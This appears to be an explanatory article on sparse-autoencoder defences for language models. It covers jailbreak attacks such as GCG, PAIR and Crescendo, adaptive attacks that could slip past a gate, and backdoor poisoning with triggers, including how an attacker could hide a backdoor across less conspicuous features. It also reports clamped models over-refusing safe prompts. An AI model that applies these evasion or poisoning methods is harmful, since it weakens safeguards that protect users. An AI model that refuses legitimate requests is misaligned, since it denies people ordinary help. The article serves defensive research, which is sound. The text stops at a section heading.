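# Light, automatic and robust defences for language models built on sparse autoencoders

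## What is a defence built on a sparse autoencoder?

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for harmful material, but a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Defences against jailbreaks can act on the prompt before it reaches the model, on the answer before it reaches the user, on the model's weights through further training, or on the numbers the model computes while producing the answer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites those numbers as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark or a language. A defence built on an SAE reads or changes these features while the model runs to stop harmful output.

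Researchers developed SAEs for language models to find out what goes on inside the models, and only later tried them as a safeguard. In an early attempt, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked for features connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and held them at high values (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

### From activations to features

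Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its value at one chosen layer is the activation $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. $d$ is 4,096 for Qwen3-8B, one of the open models covered by *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the Qwen team.

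Those numbers do not seem to stand for one concept each, so a defence probably can't just find the coordinate for weapons and watch it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of many coordinates. The second, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of such directions. If both hypotheses hold, any single coordinate takes part in many concepts, and changing it disturbs all of them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be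 one reason why defences that stop jailbreaks also damage ordinary performance.

An SAE is an attempt to unpack the mixture. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give for the common designs, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i .$$

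The encoder computes $F$ weighted sums of the activation $h$, with $F$ much larger than $d$, and the rule $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The result is the code $z$, and each of its coordinates is a feature. The decoder adds up the feature directions $d_i$ (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each multiplied by its feature's value in $z$, to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. The reconstruction error is $e = h - \hat h$, so $h = \hat h + e$ holds exactly, however good or bad the SAE is.

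Researchers train the SAE on activations that they collect by running the model over a large body of text. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where $S$ penalises codes with many active features and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter code. Nothing in the loss refers to harm, refusal or any other concept. A feature for refusal turns up if it helps to reconstruct activations cheaply, and it may turn up as one feature, as several or not at all. O'Brien and colleagues found several in Phi-3 Mini.

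The rule $\sigma$ has three common versions. Suppose the encoder's sums for three features are 1.5, 0.1 and 0.5. ReLU replaces only negative numbers with zero, so it leaves all three features active. SAEs that use ReLU depend on the penalty, usually the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), to push irrelevant features to zero, but the penalty also makes the activations of relevant features too small. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues brought to SAEs, gives each feature a learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. With a threshold of 0.3, the code becomes (1.5, 0, 0.5), and the two surviving values keep their size. TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted, keeps the $k$ largest values, zeroes the rest and needs no sparsity penalty. With $k = 2$, it gives the same code as JumpReLU in this example.

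Under ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a feature is active depends only on its own sum. Under TopK, a feature that someone is monitoring can also drop to zero because $k$ other features were stronger on that token.

L0 is the average number of features active per token. TopK fixes it in advance, while under the other rules it results from training. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, each with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Those features explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to about a third in the reconstruction error. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs are smaller, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features for each layer and $k$ set to 50 or 100. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,576 features and $k = 32$. For a given training method and number of features, a lower L0 generally means a larger error, so a defender who wants a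 code short enough to inspect has to accept that it will leave out more of the activation.

### Four uses of the code

The least intrusive use is detection. The defence computes the code, scores a chosen set of features $T$, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold:

$$\text{flag if } \sum_{i \in T} w_i\, z_i > \tau .$$

A flag can trigger a refusal, a second check or a human review. *Qwen-Scope* includes a toxicity classifier of this kind, which applies a rule to selected features. The model still uses $h$ unchanged, including the error $e$. However, the score depends only on $z$, so a sign of harm in $e$ does not affect it.

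A feature that is active on harmful text may not affect the model's answer. The usual test is to change the feature and compare the model's outputs before and after. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out SAE research, describes the simplest version, which is to add the feature's direction to the activation. Changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour is called steering, and there are two main ways to do it with an SAE.

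One is to add a fixed shift to the code. Assogba and colleagues write it as

$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}\bigl(z + \alpha\, (m \odot \Delta)\bigr) + b_{\text{dec}} + e \;=\; h + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}(m \odot \Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ holds an amount for every feature, $m$ is a list of zeros and ones that selects the features to move, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. $\Delta$ comes from pairs of prompts and is the average code on a harmful request minus the average code on the same words inside a jailbreak. Because the formula keeps the reconstruction error, the encoder cancels out, leaving a single vector on the right that is the same for every token. An operator can compute this vector once and add it without running the SAE.

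Shifting along a single feature gives $h + \alpha\, d_i$. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of such shifts on two models. Shifting along the chosen refusal feature gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts in every dataset, while shifting along a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. A shift along the wrong feature can therefore leave a model less protected than no shift, although a refusal rate near zero does not show whether the model complied or produced nonsense.

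The other way is clamping, which sets a feature to a fixed value $c$ whatever the input:

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\, d_i \quad \text{(error kept)}, \qquad h' = \hat h + (c - z_i)\, d_i \quad \text{(error dropped)}.$$

O'Brien and colleagues give both forms. In their main experiments, they add the error back and hold one refusal feature at 10 or 12. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, also keeps the error. It sets $c$ as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, which makes clamp values comparable across features. It also tests a one-sided clamp, which raises the feature to $c$ when it is below $c$ and otherwise leaves it alone. Unlike a shift, a clamp adds an amount that depends on $z_i$, which varies by token, so the encoder has to run.

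SAE insertion involves no choice of features. It replaces the activation by its reconstruction:

$$h' = \hat h = h - e .$$

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a ready-made SAE at one layer in this way and leave the model's weights unchanged. They hypothesise that forcing the activation through a sparse code changes the optimisation landscape in which an attacker searches for a working prompt. Dropping the error $e$ is the only change to the model's computation, since adding it back would make $h'$ equal to $h$ and remove the defence. As a result, the later layers run on an approximation for harmless prompts too.

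### A worked example

Take a model with only two dimensions and an SAE with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no decoder bias. For the activation $h = (2, 1)$, let the code be (1.5, 0, 0.5). The reconstruction is

$$1.5 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8,\ 0.4),$$

and the error is (0.2, 0.6). Suppose the third feature tracks some harmful subject and the defender wants it gone. Setting it to zero removes $0.5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4)$. With the error kept, the next layer receives (1.7, 0.6); with the error dropped, it receives (1.5, 0).

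The methods differ on a second activation, (1.5, 0.2). Let its code be (1.4, 0, 0), so the third feature is inactive and the error is (0.1, 0.2).

| Use | Error kept? | Next layer receives, for (2, 1) | Next layer receives, for (1.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, flag if feature 3 exceeds 0.3 | Yes | (2, 1), flagged | (1.5, 0.2), not flagged |
| Fixed shift of −0.5 on feature 3 | Yes | (1.7, 0.6) | (1.2, −0.2) |
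| Clamp feature 3 to 0 | Yes | (1.7, 0.6) | (1.5, 0.2) |
| Clamp feature 3 to 0 | No | (1.5, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| SAE insertion | No | (1.8, 0.4) | (1.4, 0) |

The shift and the error-keeping clamp give the same result on the first activation. On the second, the shift still subtracts (0.3, 0.4) even though there is nothing to remove, while the clamp changes nothing. Clamping to zero with the error kept is the only intervention in the table that leaves an activation unchanged when the unwanted feature is absent.

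The clamp loses this advantage when it raises a feature. Suppose the third feature stands for refusal instead, and the clamp sets it to 2. The first activation, where the feature was already at 0.5, moves by $1.5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2)$. The second, where it was inactive, moves by (1.2, 1.6). A clamp that amplifies refusal therefore makes the largest change on inputs where the refusal feature was inactive, and many of those will be harmless requests.

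### Measuring safety and usefulness

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. It depends on how the answers are graded. Saiyed and colleagues use two trained classifiers (WildGuard and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark) and a simple check for refusals. Such graders can disagree about an incoherent reply, which is not a refusal but does not help anyone do harm. Assogba and colleagues instead average two graders' marks for each answer and report one minus the average as a safety score, so a partly useful harmful answer receives an intermediate score. An ASR is therefore not interchangeable with a safety score or with an ASR from a different grader.

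Utility is how well the defended model still does ordinary tasks. Benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions) measure part of it. The other part is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest measures this with prompts that include questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6% of XSTest's safe prompts before O'Brien and colleagues changed anything, so a defence should be judged by how much it increases that rate. A utility score may not cover both parts. The combined score of Assogba and colleagues averages MMLU, IFEval and the fluency of the model's replies to harmful prompts, but leaves out over-refusal.

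Results also depend on what the attacker can see. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. A white-box attacker can also see the model's internals, including its weights and gradients (how a small change in the input would change the output). Either attacker can make an attack adaptive by designing or optimising it against the defended system, using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it.

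An attack can be white-box or black-box, and adaptive or not, in any combination. O'Brien and colleagues tested their clamp against GCG, an attack that uses gradients, but they generated the attack prompts on Phi-3 Mini with steering switched off. The attack had white-box access to the model but was not adaptive, because it was not optimised against the defence. Saiyed and colleagues ran GCG on the model with the SAE in place and let the gradients pass through it, which makes the attack both white-box and adaptive. PAIR, which Assogba and colleagues used, is adaptive but needs only black-box access, because a second language model revises its prompts based on the target's replies. A low ASR on prompts prepared for the undefended model shows that the defence works against existing attacks, but not whether it would work against new ones.

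### Light, automatic and robust

A defence is light if it adds little compute and memory to the undefended model on the same hardware. The figures to report are the extra time per generated token and the extra memory that the SAE, or whatever replaces it, occupies during use. Training an SAE takes additional compute once for each model and layer, and a fair account lists this separately.

A defence is more automatic the fewer human decisions it needs for each new model or threat. A person may have to choose the layer, the features, the clamp value or shift strength, and the detector's threshold. A search program can make each of these choices, but a person then has to choose the target it optimises. The number of human decisions is unlikely to reach zero, because a person still has to define what counts as harmful and how much lost utility is acceptable, but those answers can be reused for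 many models.

Robustness means a low ASR under adaptive attack at a stated loss of utility. The second half of that definition is indispensable, because a program that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, costs almost nothing to run and needs no tuning. Assogba and colleagues build the limit into their comparison: among all the settings they try, they take the one with the best safety score for which no single utility measure falls by more than a bound $v$. With adaptive ASR in place of their score, the demand on a defence with settings $\phi$ becomes

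$$\min_{\phi}\ \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_j(\text{undefended}) - U_j(\phi) \le v \ \text{ for every utility measure } j .$$

The $U_j$ should include a measure of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The attacker chooses an attack after the defender has fixed $\phi$, and testers can try only a limited number of attacks, so a measured adaptive ASR is a lower bound on what a more skilful attacker could reach. The value of $v$ matters as much as the ASR reported with it. Assogba and colleagues report values from 0.05, which allows a loss of at most five percentage points on any measure, to 1.0, at which even a model that has lost all its usefulness would qualify.

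## What did the first experiments show, and what did they cost?

O'Brien and colleagues held a single feature in Phi-3 Mini at a high value, which made the model refuse nearly every unsafe prompt in one test set. The change also made it refuse most of the safe prompts in that set and cut its school mathematics score by more than half.

### Choosing one feature out of 24,576

The first experiments used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained at every sixth layer of the model on about 2 billion tokens, mostly web text, with some chat logs and a few percent of toxic text and jailbreak prompts. The SAE after layer 6 was chosen because its training loss was far lower than the others'. Training loss measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, so layer 6 may not be the best place to control refusal.

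They used a single prompt to find candidate features, asking the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and they took the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each candidate to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a test set of safe and unsafe requests, some disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. Without a clamp, the model refused 58% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the safe ones. Only nine of the 52 candidates raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to 60% or more.

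Two candidate features stood out. With feature 22373 clamped, the model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 65% of safe ones. With feature 20528 clamped, it refused 84% and 18%. O'Brien and colleagues used 22373 in their main experiments because it had the strongest effect on unsafe prompts. If they had chosen the feature with the largest gap between the two refusal rates, they would have picked 20528. The gap was 52 points without a clamp, 66 points with 20528 and only 32 points with 22373, so clamping 22373 made the model worse at telling safe from unsafe prompts. Part of the side effects they report therefore comes from how they chose the feature.

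The existence of two such features also suggests that no single feature controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) describes a small core of SAE features shared across kinds of refusal, and many less common features specific to a style or subject.

The last choice was the clamp value. Outputs mostly began to change above 10, and both refusal rates kept rising as the value increased. O'Brien and colleagues chose 10 as a compromise and 12 for uses where safety matters most.

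### Gains and losses

| Measure (%) | No clamp | 22373 at 10 | 22373 at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Crescendo attack success rate | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| PAIR attack success rate | 91.4 | 41.1 | 10.0 |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
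| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Crescendo is a black-box, adaptive attack in which a second language model, here GPT-4o, talks to the target for up to ten turns and works towards a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues ran it on five topics, with about 100 conversations for each. With the clamp at 12, the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 40% for malware, but only from 22% to 17% for vaccine misinformation. A system prompt that told the model to resist repeated attempts brought the average success rate down slightly further, to 29%.

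The benchmark losses are harder to explain than the over-refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to MMLU, GSM8K or TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the losses came from wrong answers. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics. At a clamp of 12, the model chose option C far more often than any other, and its score of 36% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

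A gentler clamp looked much better in one test. Clamping features 20528 and 22373 at 4 cut the success rate of GCG prompts from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by three points and GSM8K rose by two. However, that attack was not adaptive. Against PAIR, an adaptive attack, clamping feature 22373 alone at 4 only reduced success from 91% to 87%. The two tests clamp different features, so they aren't a clean comparison, but the gentle clamp may well block many attacks with little loss of capability only when the attacker doesn't adapt to it.

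A second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, showed the same trade-off at very different settings. With the better of its two refusal features clamped at 2.5, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, refusals of safe ones rose from 3% to 12%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. At 3.0, GSM8K accuracy dropped to 7%. A defender therefore has to set the clamp value separately for each model, and a small error can sharply reduce accuracy.

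### Why a clamp on every input does damage

Inserting the SAE alone lowered MMLU by only two points and raised GSM8K by three, so the SAE itself did not cause the damage. The damage also does not seem specific to the refusal feature. Amplifying feature 216, a control that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, lowered some benchmark scores further than amplifying the refusal feature did. With feature 216 amplified, the model described Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

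O'Brien and colleagues do not offer a mechanism, but the clamping formula suggests one. On a typical harmless token, a clamp at $c$ adds nearly the whole of $c\,d_i$ to the activation. Suppose a later layer reads some unrelated concept by taking a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. After the clamp, it computes

$$w \cdot h' \approx w \cdot h + c\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

If the superposition hypothesis holds, $w \cdot d_i$ is small for most concepts but rarely zero. With $w \cdot d_i = 0.05$ and $c = 12$, the reading for concept $i$ is off by 0.6, and many other concepts have similar errors on every token. A strong constant push along any direction would cause such errors, which fits the result for the philosophy feature.

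One possible remedy is to multiply the feature's own value, so that it grows most where the model already uses it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with feature 22373. At a factor of 100, the model refused slightly more safe prompts and its benchmark scores were largely unchanged, but MMLU accuracy fell sharply once the factor exceeded 500. The feature apparently has small values on ordinary text too, and a large enough factor amplifies them until they disrupt the model.

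An always-on clamp looks even worse because attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, a clamp of 12 would make the model refuse about 38 more unsafe prompts and about 6,200 more safe ones at the WildGuard rates. Ordinary traffic would probably fare better, because many safe prompts in the test set resemble attacks. But even with a tenth as many additional refusals of safe prompts, the model would refuse about 16 more safe prompts for each additional unsafe one. In the abstract for a 2025 workshop, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that researchers need to understand and address these losses before anyone deploys the technique. Choosing features differently can reduce the losses, and Assogba and colleagues later reported a better trade-off with their method, CC-Delta. Another approach is to leave the model unmodified on most inputs.

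### Acting only when a gate detects risk

A gate is a detector that controls whether, or how strongly, a defence acts. For a clamp, it adds one factor to the formula:

$$h' = h + g(x)\,(c - z_i)\,d_i, \qquad 0 \le g(x) \le 1 .$$

First, the system processes the prompt $x$ with the intervention switched off. A classifier then computes a risk score from the prompt or from the model's activations on it. A hard gate compares the score with a threshold and sets $g$ to 0 or 1, while a soft gate uses the score itself as $g$. The model then generates its answer with the intervention at strength $g$. When $g$ is 0, the model behaves exactly as it would without the defence.

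Let $r$ be the share of unsafe prompts that a hard gate catches and $f$ the share of safe prompts that it flags by mistake. If the flagged prompts are typical of their kind, then

$$\text{gain kept} \approx r \times \text{gain}, \qquad \text{cost left} \approx f \times \text{cost}.$$

A clamp of 12 raised refusals of safe WildGuard prompts by 62 points, so a gate with $f = 5\%$ would reduce that rise to about 3 points. But unsafe prompts that the gate misses would reach an undefended model.

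In a first test of this idea, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 to 12 only when the WildGuard project's classifier, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model, labelled the prompt unsafe. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 27.6 points, about 73% of the 37.7-point gain from the constant clamp, and the losses on safe prompts and benchmarks were much smaller. The 73% figure is probably optimistic, because the classifier and the test prompts came from the same project. The classifier is also larger than Phi-3 Mini, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that jailbreaks can fool such classifiers.

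*CLEAR* (2026), published in August, builds a much smaller gate into the model and uses no SAE. Its intervention is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trained addition $\Delta W$ to some of the model's weight matrices. Where the original model computes $Wh$, the gated model computes

$$Wh + g(x)\,\Delta W h .$$

The gate averages the activations for the prompt's tokens at three middle and later layers and feeds the result to a two-layer network, which outputs $g(x)$. The system computes $g(x)$ once, with the adapter off, and uses that value for the entire answer. Because $g(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the gate can't adjust if a harmless-looking prompt leads to harmful text.

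Gate and adapter train together on about 262,000 labelled prompts, roughly half of them unsafe. The set includes harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks and harmful prompts in disguise, and errors on these count for more. A second term in the loss compares each unsafe prompt $u$ with each safe prompt $s$ in a batch:

$$\max\{0,\; m - (g_u - g_s)\}.$$

The term is zero when the unsafe prompt scores higher by at least the margin $m$. The adapter is trained only on unsafe prompts paired with safe answers.

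| Model | Version | HarmBench ASR (%) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unchanged | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| | Adapter always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| | Gated adapter | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Unchanged | 9.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| | Adapter always on | 1.0 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| | Gated adapter | 0.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

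The best evidence for gating is Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, which the always-on adapter lowered by 8.3 points and the gated one by 1.6, with almost the same protection. On MMLU the gate did not help this model. Gemma with the gated adapter refused twice as many safe prompts as the unchanged model, while Gemma with the always-on adapter refused slightly fewer than the unchanged model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the two adapters were trained with different objectives. These HarmBench figures come from harmful requests sent unmodified, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

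Tests on four sizes of Qwen2.5 raise a further doubt about what the gate contributes. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the ASR fell from 22.5% to 0.25% with no loss on GSM8K. But the average gate score was only 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, so the adapter must have run at similar strength on both. Something other than selectivity probably explains much of that result. It may be that training penalises large adapters and a small one does little harm. The gate separated prompts better in the 7-billion-parameter model, where a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one 96% of the time, compared with 78% in the smallest model. The average gap was still only 0.24.

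A badly trained gate can be worse than no gate. In *CLEAR*, a gate trained on Gemma with only a classification loss gave an ASR of 3.25%, and the model refused 14.4% of safe XSTest prompts. Without a gate, the always-on adapter did better on both measures and on GSM8K.

*CLEAR* also includes an exploratory adaptive test, a white-box attack that perturbs Gemma's activations directly. The attack succeeded on 0% to 18% of 100 harmful prompts against the gated defence, depending on the layer, compared with 31% to 54% against the always-on adapter. In this test, the gate also controlled an additional defence that pulled activations towards those of harmless prompts, so the figures don't describe the gated adapter alone. The attack was optimised to produce a harmful answer, but not to lower the gate's score. An attacker who can keep that score low doesn't have to defeat the adapter, and the paper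 names this as a limitation.

Gating can thus reduce the downsides of an intervention, most clearly on an 8-billion-parameter model. Nobody has yet shown this for an SAE clamp with a gate this small.

### Backdoors and the features behind them

Jailbreaks exploit a model that its developer trained in good faith. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning some of the training data, and it appears when the input contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

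*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to study two kinds of poisoning. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples carry the trigger and a false label. For a film-review classifier, this could be a negative review that contains the trigger and is labelled "positive". In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only in examples that already belong to the target class, such as positive reviews labelled "positive". The poisoning is harder to spot because every label is correct, but the model can still learn to associate the trigger with the class.

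Existing defences tend to work against only one of the two. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BEEAR and CRoW cut the average ASR of dirty-label attacks to 17% and 16% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard did the reverse, with 31% for clean-label attacks and 92% for dirty-label ones. (Here ASR is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output.)

To look for a reason, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger in the input. For each of the four combinations, they measured the margin $g$, which is the model's raw score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the correct one. (This $g$ has nothing to do with a gate.) The first letter of each superscript gives the model, clean (C) or poisoned (P), and the second gives the input, clean (C) or with the trigger (T). The total shift $g^{PT} - g^{CC}$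 then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{(g^{CT} - g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger alone}} + \underbrace{(g^{PC} - g^{CC})}_{\text{poisoned weights alone}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

For a dirty-label attack on Gemma-2-9B-IT with a phrase as the trigger, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the weights alone almost nothing, and the interaction 18.2. A large interaction is almost guaranteed, because a backdoor only counts as successful if it has little effect without its trigger. Tracing the shift to features was more informative. Zeng and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by how strongly its direction favours the target label over the correct one, and kept the 60 features whose contribution changed most. They then sorted these by average activation in the four combinations of weights and trigger.

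| Feature type | When it is active | Example: CC, CT, PC, PT | Dirty-label share | Clean-label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Strongly only in the poisoned model with the trigger | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 14.1 | 51% | 21% |
| Suppressed | In the other combinations, but not in that one | 15.6, 14.9, 13.0, 0.0 | 23% | 18% |
| Mixed | Any pattern that fits no other type, such as active everywhere and stronger with the backdoor | 27.6, 26.1, 28.7, 52.9 | 18% | 41% |
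| Weight-modified | More in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 2.8, 2.8, 9.5, 9.8 | 8% | 19% |

The shares combine results for three triggers (a rare token, a phrase and a style of syntax) for Gemma-2-9B-IT on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings (three models, three datasets and the three triggers). In the clean-label attacks, mixed features were the most common. The increase in weight-modified features is less consistent, and Gemma-2-9B-IT had few of them on film reviews under either kind of poisoning.

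Zeng and colleagues argue that this explains the split between defences. BEEAR and CRoW treat a backdoor as a separable component, which suits interaction features. RepGuard reshapes the model's representations more broadly, which suits a backdoor that shares features with normal work. The explanation is plausible, but "mixed" is a catch-all category, and its size depends on the thresholds. A feature counts as interaction only if it is more than twice as active in the poisoned model with the trigger as in any other combination. The example in the table rises from 28.7 to 52.9, so it falls just short.

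### What a validation experiment proves

Zeng and colleagues then clamped features to test whether they have a causal role. They gave the selection procedure no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It compares each feature's average activation on the inputs to be protected, $\mu_i^{\text{sus}}$, with its average on a small set of clean inputs, $\mu_i^{\text{cal}}$, relative to its usual spread $\sigma_i^{\text{cal}}$:

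$$s_i = \frac{\lvert \mu_i^{\text{sus}} - \mu_i^{\text{cal}} \rvert}{\sigma_i^{\text{cal}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The features with the highest scores receive reference values from another model, and the reconstruction error stays in place. One version takes the values from the public pretrained model, and the other from a clean model fine-tuned for the same task.

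Both versions worked against both kinds of poisoning. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the pretrained reference cut the ASR of a dirty-label attack with a rare token on AG News from 100% to 1.7%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell from 93.0% to 92.2%. Its weakest result was an ASR of 28%, for a clean-label attack on LLM-LAT, the safety-related dataset. With the fine-tuned reference, the ASR was at most 15.4% in every setting, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

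Changing the chosen features while keeping the rest of the activation made the attacker's output rare, which supports the claim that those features, taken together, affect the behaviour under the conditions of the test. But the experiment doesn't show that each feature matters, or that the model can't produce the behaviour in another way. It also doesn't directly test the explanation for the split between defences, because the clamped features were selected by a different procedure than the 60 that Zeng and colleagues sorted into types. Clamping one type at a time would test that explanation more directly.

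Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they reached with minimal loss of accuracy, but measuring ASR requires the trigger, which a real defender does not have. The selection also depends on how many of the protected inputs contain the trigger. The interaction feature in the table rises from 0.4 to 14.1 in the poisoned model. If every protected input had the trigger, the feature's average would rise by 13.7, but if only one in a thousand did, it would rise by about 0.014, which could be too small to distinguish from noise. The stronger of the two references raises a more basic problem, because a defender who has a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could use that model instead.

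O'Brien and colleagues came closer to testing a defence. They measured refusals of harmless requests and general ability, and ran two attacks that could respond to the clamp. These tests revealed the clamp's drawbacks. Zeng and colleagues present their clamping as validation, not a finished defence. They note that it still needs feature selection and calibration, and that its efficiency may depend on the SAE's size and the layer. They say more automated, lightweight and robust versions remain to be built. Their experiments mostly resemble classification tasks, and they leave larger models, open-ended generation, several triggers at once and adaptive poisoning to future work. They also warn that an attacker who knows the method could spread a backdoor over less conspicuous features or entangle it further with features the model needs.

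## Can the features be chosen without a person?

O'Brien and colleagues chose their refusal feature themselves after testing 52 candidates. Statistical tests on a few thousand example prompts can now pick features without anybody inspecting them. But a person still has to supply the examples, and the layer and strength still come from trial and error.

### Five decisions

A steering defence needs a layer with an SAE, a set of features, a direction in which to move each feature, a strength, and examples of the threat.

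A defence can only change features that the SAE has learned, so the choice of SAE limits every other choice. O'Brien and colleagues chose theirs by training loss, but reconstruction quality may be a poor guide. Assogba and colleagues tested their method, CC-Delta, with 13 ready-made Gemma SAEs of different sparsity at the same layer. They found no consistent link between either L0 or the share of unexplained variance and the trade-off between safety and utility. A defender therefore has to test an SAE to see whether it suits the task.

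Choosing the features is the hardest part. An SAE with 65,536 features has more than two billion possible pairs, and even more sets of three or more, so practical methods score each feature separately and take the highest-scoring ones. For direction, a defence can raise features that accompany refusal, lower features that support harmful answers, or do both. The right strength differs between models, as the clamps on Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B showed.

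The examples of the threat determine what the scores measure. Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones tends to find features for harmful subjects, while comparing a plain request with a disguised version of it tends to find features that respond to the disguise.

### Why text labels are a weak guide

Public SAE collections often come with labels, which make it easy to search for a feature such as "refusal" or "weapons". A language model writes each label after reading passages where the feature is active. The label therefore describes what turns the feature on, which may differ from what the feature does to the answer.

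Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found this gap in *Look Before You Steer* when they looked for features that control refusal. They took the 300 features whose activity differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text, clamped each one, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, only 75 of the 300 changed the probabilities enough to pass a low threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B all 300 passed, so the size of the gap depends on the model and the SAE.

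An effective defence can also use features whose labels look irrelevant. Assogba and colleagues list the 25 features that CC-Delta ranked highest on Llama-3.1-8B. The first has a label about freedom of speech and assembly, which sounds related. Others have labels about health-conscious drinks, Java classes and the word "aus", and four have no recorded activations to base a label on. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) reports a similar list for making a model's text less toxic. Two of the top five features have labels about anger or vulgar language, and the other three have labels about arts and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results.

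Someone who picked features by label would have chosen a very different set from the ones in these lists. This does not prove that the labels are wrong, because both methods move many features together, and a feature can score highly without contributing much to the result.

### How CC-Delta selects features

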